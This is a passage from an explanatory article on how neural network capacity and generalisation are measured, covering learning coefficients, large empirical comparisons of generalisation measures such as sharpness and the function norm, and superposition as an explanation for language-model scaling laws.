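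Suppose a model has two weights between −1 and 1, and its loss above the minimum is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a disc that covers about 0.008% of the square of possible settings. The disc's area is proportional to the loss threshold ε, so λ = 1 and there are two effective parameters. Now suppose the network multiplies its input by both weights in turn, and the correct output is always zero. The loss is then proportional to (w₁w₂)², so one weight can have any value as long as the other is near zero. If the loss equals (w₁w₂)², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a cross that covers 5.6% of the square. In this case λ = ½, so there is one effective parameter.

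The coefficient λ is directly linked to how well a Bayesian learner predicts. Such a learner averages over all parameter settings, giving more weight to those that fit the data. If the model can represent the true distribution, the learner's expected excess loss on new data is about λ/N for large N. Using the parameter count W instead would give W/(2N).

In 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced the local learning coefficient, which applies the same idea to the neighbourhood of one trained solution. They estimate it as

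$$\hat\lambda=\frac{N}{\ln N}\left(\text{average training loss nearby}-\text{training loss at the solution}\right),$$

where the average is over settings sampled near the solution, with low-loss settings more likely. In a flat region the loss rises little, so the estimate is low.

The measure can also distinguish different kinds of superposition. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues applied it to a two-dimensional version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, where features form regular polygons. Training tended to move from arrangements with high loss and a low coefficient to ones with lower loss and a higher coefficient, while the VC dimension stayed the same.

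However, the error formula assumes Bayesian learning with a lot of data, while ordinary training follows a single path through the parameters. The estimate of the local learning coefficient also depends on how well the sampling explores the neighbourhood, which is hard to check in a large network. The two large comparisons of trained networks below did not include this measure.

### A comparison of 40 measures

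Until 2019, researchers usually tested a new measure on a handful of networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures. They chose three values for each of seven training and design choices, including width, depth, batch size and learning rate, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They stopped training at the same loss each time so that differences in fit to the training data wouldn't reveal which networks generalized better. Repeated runs and a second image dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

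Their score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure puts the networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps, −1 if it reverses the order and 0 if there is no relationship. A measure could score well just by tracking one influential choice, such as depth. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one choice, and averaged the results over all seven choices.

| Measure | All networks together | One choice varied at a time |
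|---|---|---|
| VC dimension bound | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap with random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The VC bound ranked the networks in slightly the wrong order, largely because deeper networks had higher bounds but smaller gaps. The spectral bound, among the better-known proposals for replacing VC dimension, did even worse. The best measure in the table used the smallest relative change to the weights, in the worst direction, that raises the training error to 10%. When only one choice varied, this measure did slightly better than the noisy copy of the true answer.

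Jiang and colleagues pointed out that they tested only small convolutional networks trained to classify images. A correlation between a measure and good generalisation also doesn't show that the measured property causes it.

### Newer comparisons

Zhang and Louis asked whether these measures stay stable when generalisation does. They trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on pictures of clothing. With one standard optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With a second optimiser, it was near 0.1 and changed direction as the training set grew. Lowering the second optimiser's learning rate to a tenth brought the path norm back above 100,000. The error on new images hardly changed. The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training image.

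A PAC-Bayes measure that had done fairly well in earlier comparisons was steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, even though the networks' errors on the three datasets were very different. Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data. In the description-length formula, a probability of 1/2^B corresponds to about B bits, and data with a simple pattern needs fewer. This bound ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the fall in error as the training set grew. However, they calculated it with a Gaussian process that approximates a very wide network, so it cannot reflect the choice of optimiser or the features that a network learns.

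A single number may also be too restrictive for predicting generalization. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired four measures of sharpness with four of complexity. When one network was lower than another on both measures in a pair, they tested the prediction that it would also have a smaller gap between training loss and test loss. If a pair contains no information about the gap, this prediction should be wrong about half the time.

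The size of the neighbourhood used to measure sharpness made a large difference. For one ResNet trained without normalisation, the length of the weight vector combined with sharpness at the solution was wrong 49.5% of the time. Measuring sharpness over a wider neighbourhood reduced this to 3.4%. The most consistent measure of complexity was the function norm, the overall size of the network's outputs on a reference dataset. When Cheng and colleagues pooled networks with different architectures, optimisers or datasets, the function norm with wide-neighbourhood sharpness was wrong in 2 to 7% of comparisons, compared with 8 to 31% for the length of the weight vector.

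These results are much better than those of 2019, but the tests differ. Cheng and colleagues left out every comparison in which the two measures disagreed. They also measured the gap in loss, whereas Jiang and colleagues used error rates. Larger outputs usually make wrong answers more confident, which raises the loss, so the function norm may partly measure overconfidence. For a wide ResNet without normalisation, even the function norm was wrong about 30% of the time.

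Both new studies favour measures of what a network computes over measures of its individual weights, which is reasonable because many different sets of weights compute the same function.

### Superposition and scaling laws

None of the measures so far explains why the loss of language models falls so regularly as the models grow. Liu and colleagues propose that superposition is a major cause. Their argument concerns the total loss rather than the generalisation gap, because they train their toy models on new examples at every step, so there is no fixed training set to overfit.

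The experiments used a version of the toy model with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, and controlled superposition by changing how strongly training shrank the weights. With little superposition, a layer of width m stores roughly the m most frequent features and drops the rest, so the loss depends on how often the dropped features occur. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls like 1/m^(α−1), so its rate of decline depends on the data.

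With strong superposition, the layer stores all or most features and the loss comes from interference. When a single feature is active, the squared error in another feature's reading is proportional to the squared overlap between the two features' directions, which averages about 1/m when directions are spread evenly in a layer of width m. The ReLU and the biases remove some of the interference but don't change how it shrinks with width, so the loss is also proportional to 1/m. The toy models followed this rule for a range of feature frequencies. When a few features were much more common than the rest, the directions were not evenly spread and the loss fell faster, roughly like 1/m^(2(α−1)).

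To test the idea on language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. They fitted

$$\text{loss}=\frac{C}{m^{a}}+\text{constant}$$

to four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, where the constant depends on the family and the test data. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. They also derived an exponent from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers had fitted to a separate set of models. In those models the number of parameters grows like m^2.52, and the part of the loss that depends on model size falls like 1/W^0.35. Multiplying the two exponents gives 0.88 ± 0.06.

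Both figures are close to the predicted value of 1, although the first is more than two standard errors below it. But several mechanisms could produce an exponent near 1. Liu and colleagues cite a model in which many parts of a network perform the same task with independent noise. If the number of parts is proportional to m, averaging over them also makes the squared error fall as 1/m, without any superposition.

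Width also doesn't vary alone in these families, because wider models usually have more layers and always have more parameters. Since W grows like m^2.52, a loss that falls like 1/m^0.91 also falls like 1/W^0.36, so the data could equally support an explanation based on parameter count. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth grows with width and may account for part of the loss.

Their measurements of overlap don't settle the matter either, because random directions follow the same 1/m rule. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the model's output layer but don't identify what causes the loss throughout the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers change the width or the feature statistics. A more distinctive prediction of the theory is that, if tokens are the relevant features, the part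 of the loss due to width should stop following a power law and vanish once the width reaches the vocabulary size. If language has more independent features than the vocabulary has tokens, the power law could continue to larger widths.

### Which measure for which question

The choice of measure depends on whether one wants a limit, a guarantee, a ranking or a forecast.

| Question | Most suitable measure | Main limitation |
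|---|---|---|
| How many inputs can an architecture label in every possible way? | VC dimension, with the limit from finite precision | Ignores what training can find |
| How many facts can a trained model store? | Bits per parameter | Varies with training, architecture and how often each fact appears |
| How high can the error on new data be? | Description length or PAC-Bayes | Usually covers a compressed or substitute model, and is still loose |
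| Which of several trained networks has the smaller gap? | Sharpness over a wide neighbourhood, together with the function norm | Rests on correlations in image classifiers, and fails for some architectures |
| How will the loss change as models grow? | A power law fitted to smaller models | Doesn't show whether superposition or something else causes the trend |
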